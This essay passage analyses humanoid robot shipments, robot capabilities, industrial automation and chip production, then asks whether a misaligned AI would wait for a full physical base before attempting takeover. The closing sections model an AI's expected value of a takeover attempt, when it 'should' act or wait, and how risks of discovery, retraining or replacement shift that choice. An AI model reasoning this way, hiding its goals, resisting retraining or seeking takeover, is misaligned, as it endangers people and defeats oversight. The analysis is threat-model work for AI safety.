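The leading AI companies are now entering the field too. 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has confirmed that the company will build a humanoid and expects to demonstrate something in 2027. OpenAI would then make both the robot and the model that controls it, so no separate robot maker could notice if the model misbehaved.

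Some humanoids already cost less than a car. Unitree launched its G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, and the cheapest version has no working fingers. 1X, a US-Norwegian company, asks $20,000 for a household robot called NEO, which an employee can operate remotely when the robot can't do a task on its own. Musk has said Optimus should cost $20,000–30,000 once Tesla makes it in large numbers.

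American companies are planning factories that could make far more humanoid robots than they ship now. Figure said in March 2025 that its first production line could make 12,000 robots a year. Tesla said in January 2026 that it would stop making two of its car models in Fremont, California, and use the space for a line designed to make a million robots a year. But the research firm Omdia estimated that Figure and Tesla each shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025. Elon Musk had hoped Tesla would build at least 5,000 that year.

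### How many robots have companies shipped?

The market research firm IDC estimated that companies shipped about 18,000 humanoids in 2025, roughly six times as many as in 2024. Omdia estimated about 13,000 for the same year. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ even more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three, Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives IDC's estimate, and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives the highest.

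| Who counted | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 5,100 | about 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | about 5,500 | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | about 4,700 | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | no figure | more than 30,000 from Chinese companies |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 (China) | no figure | more than 40,000 from Chinese companies |

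The 2025 figures for Counterpoint and IDC are calculated from their growth rates. The two highest counts come from Chinese industry bodies, which have an interest in reporting large numbers. Some of the difference may also come from how each organisation defines a humanoid, since several companies sell robots with a human-like upper body on wheels. Unitree excludes these wheeled robots from its total of about 18,000 humanoids built by August 2026 (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026).

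The three market research firms at least agree that shipments rose about four- or fivefold in a year. Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, bringing its nine-month total above 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a forecast of 60,000 for the whole year. Counterpoint's count would reach that if companies shipped another 22,000 in the fourth quarter. For comparison, factories installed about 540,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

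Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 8,400 and 5,900 in the first half of 2026, together three-quarters of the world total by TechNode's figures. Estimates of the Chinese share range from 78% to 97%, probably because IDC's 78% is the share of robots sold in China, while the higher figures are the share made by Chinese companies.

Chips and robots are accumulating in different countries. The United States has most of the largest AI data centres but ships few humanoids, while China ships thousands of humanoids a month but is short of advanced chips. An AI in an American data centre could in principle control robots in China over the internet, but either government could cut that connection or restrict exports. The separation will shrink if Tesla and Figure run their factories at full capacity or Huawei catches up in chips. Both countries are trying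 to make up for what they lack.

### How many of them do useful work?

Until recently, many buyers wanted humanoids for research. Research and education customers provided about three-quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. This seems to be changing. According to TechNode, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of all humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier.

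However, "commercial" work includes entertaining people. Counterpoint attributes most of the third-quarter growth to shops, theme parks and other public places. AgiBot has more than 300 robots performing and leading educational tours at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China, and 100 working as shopping guides in ASDA stores. AgiBot says its X2 walks around a shop for more than ten hours a day. That is some evidence that the robot's legs and batteries last, but little evidence about its hands, because a guide hardly needs them.

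Factory work is closer to what an AI would need. Gasgoo reports that AgiBot's G2 now tests tablets along the whole quality-inspection line at a plant in Nanchang and keeps up with production. The G2 has wheels, which are simpler than legs and adequate on a flat floor. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that other Chinese manufacturers have robots on trial factory lines.

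Figure has published unusually detailed results from a BMW plant in South Carolina. Over 11 months, its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours of operation. Figure said the forearm was the hardware that failed most often, because it packs many motors and cables into a small space. Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robots were not yet doing a significant amount of work in the company's factories.

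### What can the robots do?

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this type. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, an Apptronik Apollo 2 humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into the right containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, while a second Google model kept track of the job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

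Google did not publish the length of the trial, the number of attempts or the speed of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the robot is as fast as a worker or how often it broke down. It is also unclear what counts as one success. If the 96% applies to each bracket and a car needs ten, the robot would get all ten right on about 66% of cars (0.96^10), and somebody would have to correct the others.

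Results outside the factory vary more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closes the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time and moves a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time. It sweeps rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time, but the model Google used for comparison never completed the lid or dustpan task.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. It gets five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts each task ten times, in a different room and layout each time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

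Astra succeeded in every attempt at four tasks: playing a toy piano, using an abacus, fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, and walking to a goal. The other models also reached the goal every time. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models put a total of only five dishes in the dishwasher. A simulation also cannot show whether a real robot's motors would overheat or its fingers would break.

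The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots without legs. Its benchmark has 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same acceleration across many benchmarks. It measures progress by the odds that the best system beats an older reference model. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. If that pace continued for a year, Playground calculates, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading real-robot benchmark, each taking minutes and costing about $12. For now, robots are slow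 and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. $12 would also be far too much for a job like putting away a plate, which a person does in seconds.

### Is the problem the mind or the body?

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about why humanoids were not yet very useful. Cotra thought the main problem was probably the AI controlling them, as she believed it was for self-driving cars. Lee thought the bodies were inadequate too. If Cotra was right, an AI that became clever enough could immediately make good use of the robots companies were already producing.

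Progress since then supports Cotra. In XDOF's tests, switching to a new model doubled the robot's success rate within two months, which suggests the earlier model had used the arms badly. Playground's two highest-ranked systems are now general-purpose language models, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, had expected little from such models. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he said in an interview quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*.

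Brooks made a separate argument about touch in a September 2025 essay on why today's humanoids won't learn dexterity. Companies hope to train robots on videos of people using their hands, but video does not record what the fingers feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which let a person feel when a glass is starting to slip or a screw has caught its thread. Robots have nothing comparable, so nobody has collected the data that would teach an AI to use such a sense. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lidar to cameras that see less well than people do.

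Some tasks seem not to need touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed a set of challenges for humanoids and assumed that a robot would have to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he describes visiting the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. He concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. This weakens Brooks's argument about tasks that a camera can see, but it is less relevant to reaching behind a server to push in a cable, where the hand blocks the view.

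Lee's point about durability has held up better, partly because few of these tests measure it. He described a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If such a robot worked 70 hours a week and each weekly repair cost $1,400, repairs alone would cost $20 an hour, about what many American warehouse workers earn. With one such repair a year, the cost would be about 40 cents an hour. A human body heals small injuries and can work for decades. Figure's trouble with forearms shows that a robot's most useful parts may also be its most fragile.

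Lee also thinks practical problems delay machines that already work. In 2020 he visited a university to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements, and expected them to spread quickly. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He could not say exactly why, but suspected reliability, maintenance and low profit margins.

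These disagreements explain much of the gap between Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI (more likely than not within ten years) and Lee's (under 10% within twenty). Lee's median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might bypass robots by inventing nanotechnology, so slow progress in robotics would lower her estimate but not rule out her forecast.

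Cotra said she would expect self-sufficient AI later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, which it clearly has not. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, "will be a sign that I'm wrong", because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for clumsy hands. By some counts, shipments have since risen at least fourfold in a year. But Lee was assuming cheap, reliable robots that took over people's jobs, and a robot that entertains visitors at a theme park does not show that companies can make robots like that.

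### How long would it take to make 100 million robots?

Lee estimated that once a prototype had all the necessary abilities, companies would need another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion robots. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. If companies make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total made after n years is:

10,000 × (2^n − 1)

If production of humanoid robots starts at 10,000 a year and doubles every year, the total built reaches 10 million after about 10 years, 100 million after about 13 and a billion after nearly 17. If production triples every year instead, the total after n years is 10,000 × (3^n − 1) ÷ 2, which reaches 10 million after about 7 years and 100 million after about 9.

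Cotra and Lee therefore disagree more about whether Cotra's ten years have started than about how fast production can grow. Cotra would count today's robots if their bodies turn out to be good enough. If companies made 60,000 robots in 2026 and doubled production every year, they would have made 10 million by the middle of 2033 and 100 million by late 2036, close to the end of the ten years. If today's robots are not good enough, the ten years start with the first one that is.

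Growth has recently been much faster than doubling every year, but it started from a very small number. TechNode cites a forecast of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of 70% a year. At that rate, companies would have made a total of 10 million by the end of 2034 and would reach 100 million in 2039. IDC expects more than 750,000 in 2030, which is also somewhat below yearly doubling from 60,000. Yearly doubling cannot last forever, because companies that started at 10,000 robots a year would have to make 82 million in the fourteenth year, nearly as many as the cars and trucks the world now makes annually.

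These totals include robots that have already worn out. The table shows how many years it takes to reach 10 million or 100 million working robots, starting from 10,000 a year.

| How long each robot lasts | 10 million, doubling | 100 million, doubling | 10 million, tripling | 100 million, tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | 10.0 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Three years | 10.2 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
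| One year | 11.0 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| One month | 14.1 | 17.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 |

Wear makes little difference while production is growing this fast, because most of the robots are new. If production doubled every year, wear would delay each milestone by just one year, even if every robot lasted only a year. Wear matters more once growth stops. To keep 100 million robots working, factories would have to make 10 million a year if each lasted ten years, and 100 million a year if each lasted one.

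Repairs could also keep an AI dependent on a large number of people. If each of 100 million robots broke down once a week and took a technician two hours to fix, the repairs would require 5 million full-time technicians. If each broke down once a year, about 100,000 would be enough. Robots that could repair each other would need even fewer technicians, but they would have to replace small motors and thread cables through a forearm, which is much harder than putting a plate in a dishwasher.

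## Would the same motives go on to automate chip plants, factories and mines?

People still run the factories that make humanoid robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) contrasts robots that exist only because human industry keeps making them with a robot population that builds more robots than it loses. Once robots could replace their own losses, their number might level off, or it might keep growing faster and faster in an industrial explosion, with robots and automated factories building more robots and factories.

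Companies already want to buy data centres, gas turbines and robots. An AI that meant to do without people would also need chip plants, tool factories and mines that run without human workers. The largest step in the commercial build-out reply is the claim that someone would pay for those too.

### Why companies might automate the whole supply chain

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that chip makers and their suppliers would automate because it would let them produce more, faster and at lower cost. She doubts that regulation, workplace habits or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. The industry likes new technology, and because it sells mostly to other businesses, it faces fewer rules than one that serves the public. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could take over its work.

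She expects AI research to be automated before AI production. The resulting systems could learn new skills, including mining and chipmaking, from far less data. After that, she writes in a later post, automating production would mainly mean deploying AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate.

AI companies have begun to take over their suppliers' work, but mostly the part people do on computers. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) reports that nearly every major AI company is designing its own chips or considering it. They still compete for the same few factories, memory makers and packaging plants. Elon Musk's Terafab project would go further by building a chip plant. According to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, but its chief executive, C. C. Wei, insists that TSMC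 would have to operate the plant.

### How quickly could robots double?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the automation of industry into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, using phone cameras and microphones to watch each one and give advice in real time. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build almost anything, and do so faster because small objects take less time to make.

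Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better advice might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what each firm produces, and office workers who lost their jobs to AI might double the number of manual workers by taking manual jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down. The estimate looks generous. The best firms produce more partly because they have better machines, which other firms would not get from advice, and doubling the workers in a factory without adding machines would not double its output.

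One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the doubling time for the second stage is based on US manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only more buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to double their stock (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar think that AI management could make this two to four times faster, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. But the calculation leaves out wear and the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

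The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The estimate rises to between one and two years when it includes the expense of building new factories in a hurry, then falls to about a year on the assumption that AI would replace the engineers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

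In practice they expect the first doublings to take a few years each. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock, based on the history of other industries. If the first doubling took one year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The stock would then be 512 times as large after a little over five years. They estimate the eventual limit on doubling speed from biology, where rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

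### Binder's calculation from US industry data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes mines and power stations in his analysis, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and companion tables that record the equipment each industry holds. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that no new technology arrives.

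The idea is easiest to see in an economy with a single product. Suppose that it makes $100 of output a year, using up $50 in materials and $10 in worn-out equipment, and that it needs $70 of equipment to do this. It has $40 left to turn into new equipment, so it can grow by 57% a year (40 ÷ 70) and double in a little over a year. With many industries, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series on the subject, sets up the same balance for all of them at once:

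x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. Per dollar of output, A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, D the equipment it wears out, and B the equipment it needs. Solving the equation gives the fastest steady growth the economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Human labour limits growth today, because a new factory is useless without workers. In Binder's model, a $30,000 robot body replaces each physical worker, and would pay for itself in six weeks if it did $30 of work an hour around the clock. The table shows how the doubling time, calculated from his growth rates, changes as he adds complications. Each row includes the complications in the rows above it.

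| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with equipment used as much as today (years) | Doubling time with equipment used around the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing power cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mines and fuel producers need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Deliveries take a month and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

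The result does not depend much on cheap robots. If robots and computing power cost ten times as much, an economy that used its equipment as it does today would still double in about two years. Oil is a greater constraint, because cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown about fourfold. Binder thinks an economy running on solar or nuclear power would keep growing, but more slowly.

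Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for an industrial explosion. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output now and would make up 17% in an economy growing as fast as possible. Construction would rise from under 5% to almost 20%. Data centres and robot factories, which excite investors most now, would together make up only about 2%. So the boom supplies a small part of what an industrial explosion would need, and most of the rest is heavy industry.

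Changing the mix takes time. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow from its current state if people keep consuming as much as they do now. He measures the economy's size by its energy production, which takes roughly four to five years to double. With half of output reinvested and half-year construction delays, the next doubling takes 2.3 years. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

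A simpler model in the same part, more relevant to the reply, has investors put a fixed share of national output each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total production doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical equipment and buildings, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. For the United States, 0.1% is about $30 billion a year, a fraction of what Amazon alone is spending. If full automation worked, one determined company could start the process without a national plan.

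Binder's calculation depends on full automation, and he points out that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that this will not happen. The calculation shows how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but not whether anyone will automate the last jobs in it.

Average figures may also hide a bottleneck. In the discussion under the first part, one reader thought advanced chip production might be too complex to double every year, whatever the spending. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment needed and that companies could make up for long delivery times by expanding production. He added that he had not looked into this in detail, and that there could be a bottleneck hidden inside one of his larger industries.

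### The story in *AI 2027*

The racing ending of *AI 2027* is the fullest account of how people might build an automated industry for an AI. In the story, the company's superintelligent AI convinces the US military in mid-2028 that China is building terrifying weapons and promises weapons to match them. China's AI makes the same argument to the government in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones for new factories, where an AI plans the work and officials waive the usual rules.

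Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and the AI tells them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each part of a factory. The factories make some consumer goods and some weapons, but mostly equipment for more factories. By the end of the year they produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the zones fill up and countries around the world open new ones, which is easy because the early investors are now trillionaires.

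Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a company with a superintelligent AI could start by buying car factories and converting them to make robots, since cars and robots use similar parts. It would make humanoids, mining robots, construction robots and driverless vehicles. The precedent is the Second World War, when car makers switched to making planes and tanks.

The story is a scenario rather than evidence. Its rate of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, is 200 times the forecast for humanoids in 2026. The story also fits the commercial build-out reply less well than it first seems to. The investors want money and the workers want wages, but the governments waive the rules because they fear a war, and the AIs have encouraged that fear. An AI that has to talk two governments into an arms race is taking a risk that, according to the reply, it wouldn't need to take.

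### The last few per cent

In their debate, Cotra and Lee agreed that companies would automate much more of the supply chain, but Lee thought they would use specialised machines that handle 95 to 99% of a job and have a person do the rest. Companies would then grow by adding more of these machines and workers. He thinks this will be cheaper than designing a machine for every awkward task.

Suppose a factory pays 100 workers $60,000 a year each. Machines that replace 95 of them for $10 million save $5.7 million a year and pay for themselves in under two years. The last five workers do small, varied jobs, and special machines for those might cost another $5 million but save only $300,000 a year. The owner would need almost 17 years to recover that money, and so would keep the five workers.

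A cheap general-purpose robot would reverse that decision, because five capable humanoids at $30,000 each would pay for themselves in six months. This is why Lee treats humanoids as the main warning sign. He would conclude that people still have an essential role if robotics improves quickly but companies make few humanoids. If humanoids can take over a growing share of jobs without changes to the workplace, he thinks automation could reach 100% after a decade or so.

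Removing the last workers can also save more than their wages. The third part of Binder's series notes that a mining company with employees buys them lunch, gives its vehicles driver's cabs and runs a payroll system. Even one remaining worker may need a road, a canteen and safety equipment. Those costs could be a good reason to automate the last job at a remote mine, but they would matter less in a factory near a town.

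The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so the last few tasks left to automate can limit total production, however much is produced by the others. A car maker with unlimited wheels and few engines can still make only a few cars. Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks can move to the ones that remain. If people have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short, and he expects people to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

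That answer works for growth, but it doesn't show that the AI could do without people. After growing 20-fold in this way, the economy would employ as many people as before, all doing work that machines could not, so the AI would depend on just as many people. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while the AI still needed tens of millions of workers, though it would also have far more robots to threaten them with.

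*The Economy Is a Graph, Not a Pipeline* suggests that an AI could get around the problem by automating only a small core of the economy, which would make machine tools, wire, sheet metal, motors and whatever else the core itself needs. Such a core might grow without human labour even if people still did the jobs that are hard to automate elsewhere. But ordinary companies have little reason to build one. A motor factory makes no extra profit from having suppliers with no employees, and it buys wire from the cheapest seller. Somebody would have to want the core itself, as a government preparing for war might.

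### What is happening in chip plants?

Chip plants are already among the most automated factories in the world. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung plant in the United States, describes leading plants as fully automated except for equipment maintenance and repair.

Lee predicts something close to this, and the engineer sees little reason for companies to go further. Replacing the technicians with perfectly reliable humanoids might raise production by less than 1%. But a robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, since a single extreme-ultraviolet machine costs about $300 million. Chipmakers would want months of tests before letting robots near one.

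The engineer also doubts that AI could make the industry grow much faster. If AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available, the engineer guesses that advanced chip production might grow by 17–18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. Extreme-ultraviolet machines take four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine months including installation in the plant. Engineers then need one to two years of trial production to reduce the number of faulty chips. These delays would limit how soon an AI could have many more chips, but they wouldn't prevent it from eventually making them without people.

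Others think the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled workers, which would make automation far more valuable. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that this shortage will limit growth in chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they still consider a large expansion plausible. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Collier made a similar point about attempts to move chipmaking to America. Lee wondered whether companies would gain much more from automation than the technicians' salaries. The Samsung engineer accepts that technicians are scarce, but notes that companies can train beginners in 8 to 10 weeks and fully qualify them in two years. For now, training people looks easier than building robots that a chip maker would trust.

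Investment in chip plants is growing, though much more slowly than investment in data centres. In October 2025 the industry association SEMI (2025) expected companies to spend $116 billion in 2026 on equipment for plants that use 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips. By April SEMI (2026) had raised this forecast to $133 billion, 18% more than in 2025, and it forecast $151 billion for 2027. By comparison, capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta is rising by about 75% in 2026.

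Chip makers respond slowly even to extreme prices. Memory prices have risen steeply this year, but SEMI expects spending on equipment for memory plants to rise by only 29% in 2026, to $52 billion, and by 11% in 2027. New plants take years to build, and memory makers have lost large sums in past gluts.

TSMC is similarly careful. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital spending plan unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The plan is for a record $60–64 billion. According to Wallstreetcn, TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, and analysts expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027. It has also just announced another plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which will start production in the first half of 2028.

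SEMI expects sales of all chipmaking equipment to reach $166 billion in 2026 and $230 billion in 2028. At that growth rate, about 18% a year, annual sales would double in a little over four years, while Binder's automated economy would double its output in about a year. The present boom is therefore far from an industrial explosion, though the comparison doesn't test Binder's calculation, which assumes that robots have replaced the workers.

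### Suppliers, factories and mines

Demand for chips gives TSMC a strong reason to expand, but a much weaker one to a small company that makes one valve for one of TSMC's suppliers. ASML alone, which makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines, has more than 5,000 suppliers, according to dnhkng's *The Silicon Leash*. If 99% of them fully automated, about 50 would still need workers, and one missing part can keep a machine from shipping.

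Collier raised this problem with Cotra, who answered that general-purpose robots would take over many such jobs at once. She compared them to language models, which learned to write essays, answer history questions and program computers at about the same time, without anyone building a separate system for each. Under this view, a small supplier could rent the same robots as everyone else instead of running its own automation project.

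Ordinary factories are far from fully automated. The International Federation of Robotics counted 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory workers worldwide in 2023, or about one for every 60 people. A few factories can run unattended for a time. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to make robots since the early 2000s, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. But people still bring in parts, maintain the equipment and change the production line when the product changes. More than 20 years later, most manufacturers have not copied FANUC, which suggests that automating the remaining jobs has rarely been worth the cost.

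Large mines have gone further in automating transport. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Automation suits these mines because drivers are expensive to fly in and house, and the trucks follow the same routes all day. Mechanics still repair the trucks on site. Smaller mines with lower wages and less regular ground have less to gain from automation, and an AI would need minerals from many of them.

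Commercial demand is therefore leading companies to automate repetitive work where labour is expensive or production is very large, as in leading chip plants and big iron ore mines. Companies are also building more chip plants, but these still employ technicians. They are doing much less to automate repair, small suppliers and construction, although construction would be the largest industry in Binder's fast-growing economy. Companies could still automate these jobs for profit, but probably only after general-purpose robots become cheap and reliable enough to do them without a special machine for each.

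## Would a misaligned AI have reason to wait while people build?

Companies may need ten years or much longer to build machines that can run the whole supply chain without people, if they ever do. According to the commercial build-out reply, a misaligned AI can behave well during most of that time. But it has reason to wait only if it expects to do better that way than by acting early or never attempting a takeover.

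### When would a takeover attempt be worth it?

Carlsmith treats this as a question about incentives. For simplicity, he assumes an AI that roughly weighs the expected value of its options and judges its own chances fairly accurately. It must be able to make and carry out complicated plans, and to recognise a takeover as an option. It must also care about the results of its actions over a long enough period, because an AI that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes years.

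For an AI that meets these conditions, the decision depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI values success, how bad failure would be for it, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. A simple way to combine these is to say that an attempt is worth making if:

pS + (1 − p)F − D > B

Here p is the chance of success, S the value of success, F the value of failure, D the AI's dislike of the necessary actions, such as lying or killing, and B the value of the peaceful alternative. If S is 100, B is 20, and both F and D are zero, the AI should make the attempt if p is above 20%. If F is −50, because people would delete the AI, p must be above 47%. Raising D to 30 as well raises the threshold to 67%.

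Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk avoid most of this comparison by assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over easily in many ways. The chance of success (p) is then close to 100%, failure hardly matters, and even a slight preference for power could be enough to motivate an attempt. Every term matters for a weaker AI, and developers may be able to influence several of them through training.

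### What a growing base changes

The build-out could raise an AI's chance of taking over, because the AI might use every new data centre, robot and automated factory. The build-out could also make a takeover more valuable to the AI, because with a complete physical base it would not need the people it had defeated.

Automation also gives an AI more ways to take over. Carlsmith notes that if an AI could win only by a few specific methods, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, even fairly imprecise training against those methods might be enough to deter it. An AI that ran factories, vehicles and power stations would have more methods, so it would be more likely to find one its training had not discouraged.

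Waiting also keeps the AI's options open, since it can behave well this year and still attempt a takeover next year or decide against one. But it would not have to wait for the physical base to be complete if it was confident that it could finish building it afterwards.

But the build-out could also make peaceful alternatives to takeover more attractive. A richer economy might give an AI much of what it wants through lawful work and trade, especially if its goals are modest. People with very different values mostly trade rather than try to overthrow each other, partly because trade is safer. This is less reassuring if the AI's goals have no natural limit, or if it could take everything at little risk.

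People's defences may also improve. Carlsmith hopes that AIs too weak to take over easily will help people with alignment research, computer security and methods for controlling AI. If this work goes well, an AI's chance of taking over could fall even as the number of robots rises. The build-out therefore gives a misaligned AI a reason to wait only if the physical base grows faster than people's ability to keep control of it.

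### The price of waiting

An AI that waits might lose its opportunity. People might discover its goals, its developers might change those goals through further training or replace it with a newer model, or a rival AI might overtake it. Let h be the chance each year that one of these things happens. If the AI cares only about whether it eventually succeeds, waiting t years is worthwhile if:

later chance of success × (1 − h)^t > chance of success now

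Suppose that an attempt has a 1% chance of success now and would have a 10% chance in three years. If h, the annual chance of losing the opportunity, is 30%, the AI has a 34% chance of keeping its opportunity for three years. Waiting then gives it a 3.4% chance of success, so it should wait. If h is 60%, waiting gives it a 0.6% chance, so it should act now. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

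The table shows the yearly risk at which waiting and acting now are equally good. Above that risk, the AI should act now.

| Chance of success now | Chance of success later | Years of waiting | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3 | 54% |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 21% |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 3 | 18% |
| 80% | 90% | 1 | 11% |

A slow build-out gives a misaligned AI much less reason to wait. If it expects its chance of a successful takeover to rise from 1% to 10%, it can tolerate a yearly risk of losing that chance of up to 54% if the rise takes three years, but only 21% if it takes ten. Several moderate risks can combine into a large one. If each year brings a 10% chance of discovery, a 20% chance of retraining, a 30% chance of replacement and a 10% chance of being overtaken, and these are independent, the AI has only a 45% chance of avoiding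 all four in a given year (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9).

The last two rows show why even a patient AI would eventually act. Waiting can multiply a 1% chance of success many times over, but it can raise an 80% chance by at most a quarter, so even a small yearly risk can make further waiting a mistake.

The model leaves out what an AI would lose if its takeover attempt failed. If people catch an AI attempting a takeover, they will probably delete it or change it drastically. If it behaves well and a newer AI replaces it, it might still have achieved some of what it wanted. An AI that strongly dislikes failure would therefore wait longer than the table suggests, or never make the attempt.

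Replacement is a serious problem for any AI that plans years ahead, because developers now release new models every few months. If an AI cares only about what it can do itself, h is close to 100% and it has almost no reason to wait. It has more reason to wait if it expects its successors to share its goals, perhaps because the same company trains them in similar ways. But if the developer changes its training methods, the goals may change too, and the AI may not be able to tell.

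### Patient AIs in two stories

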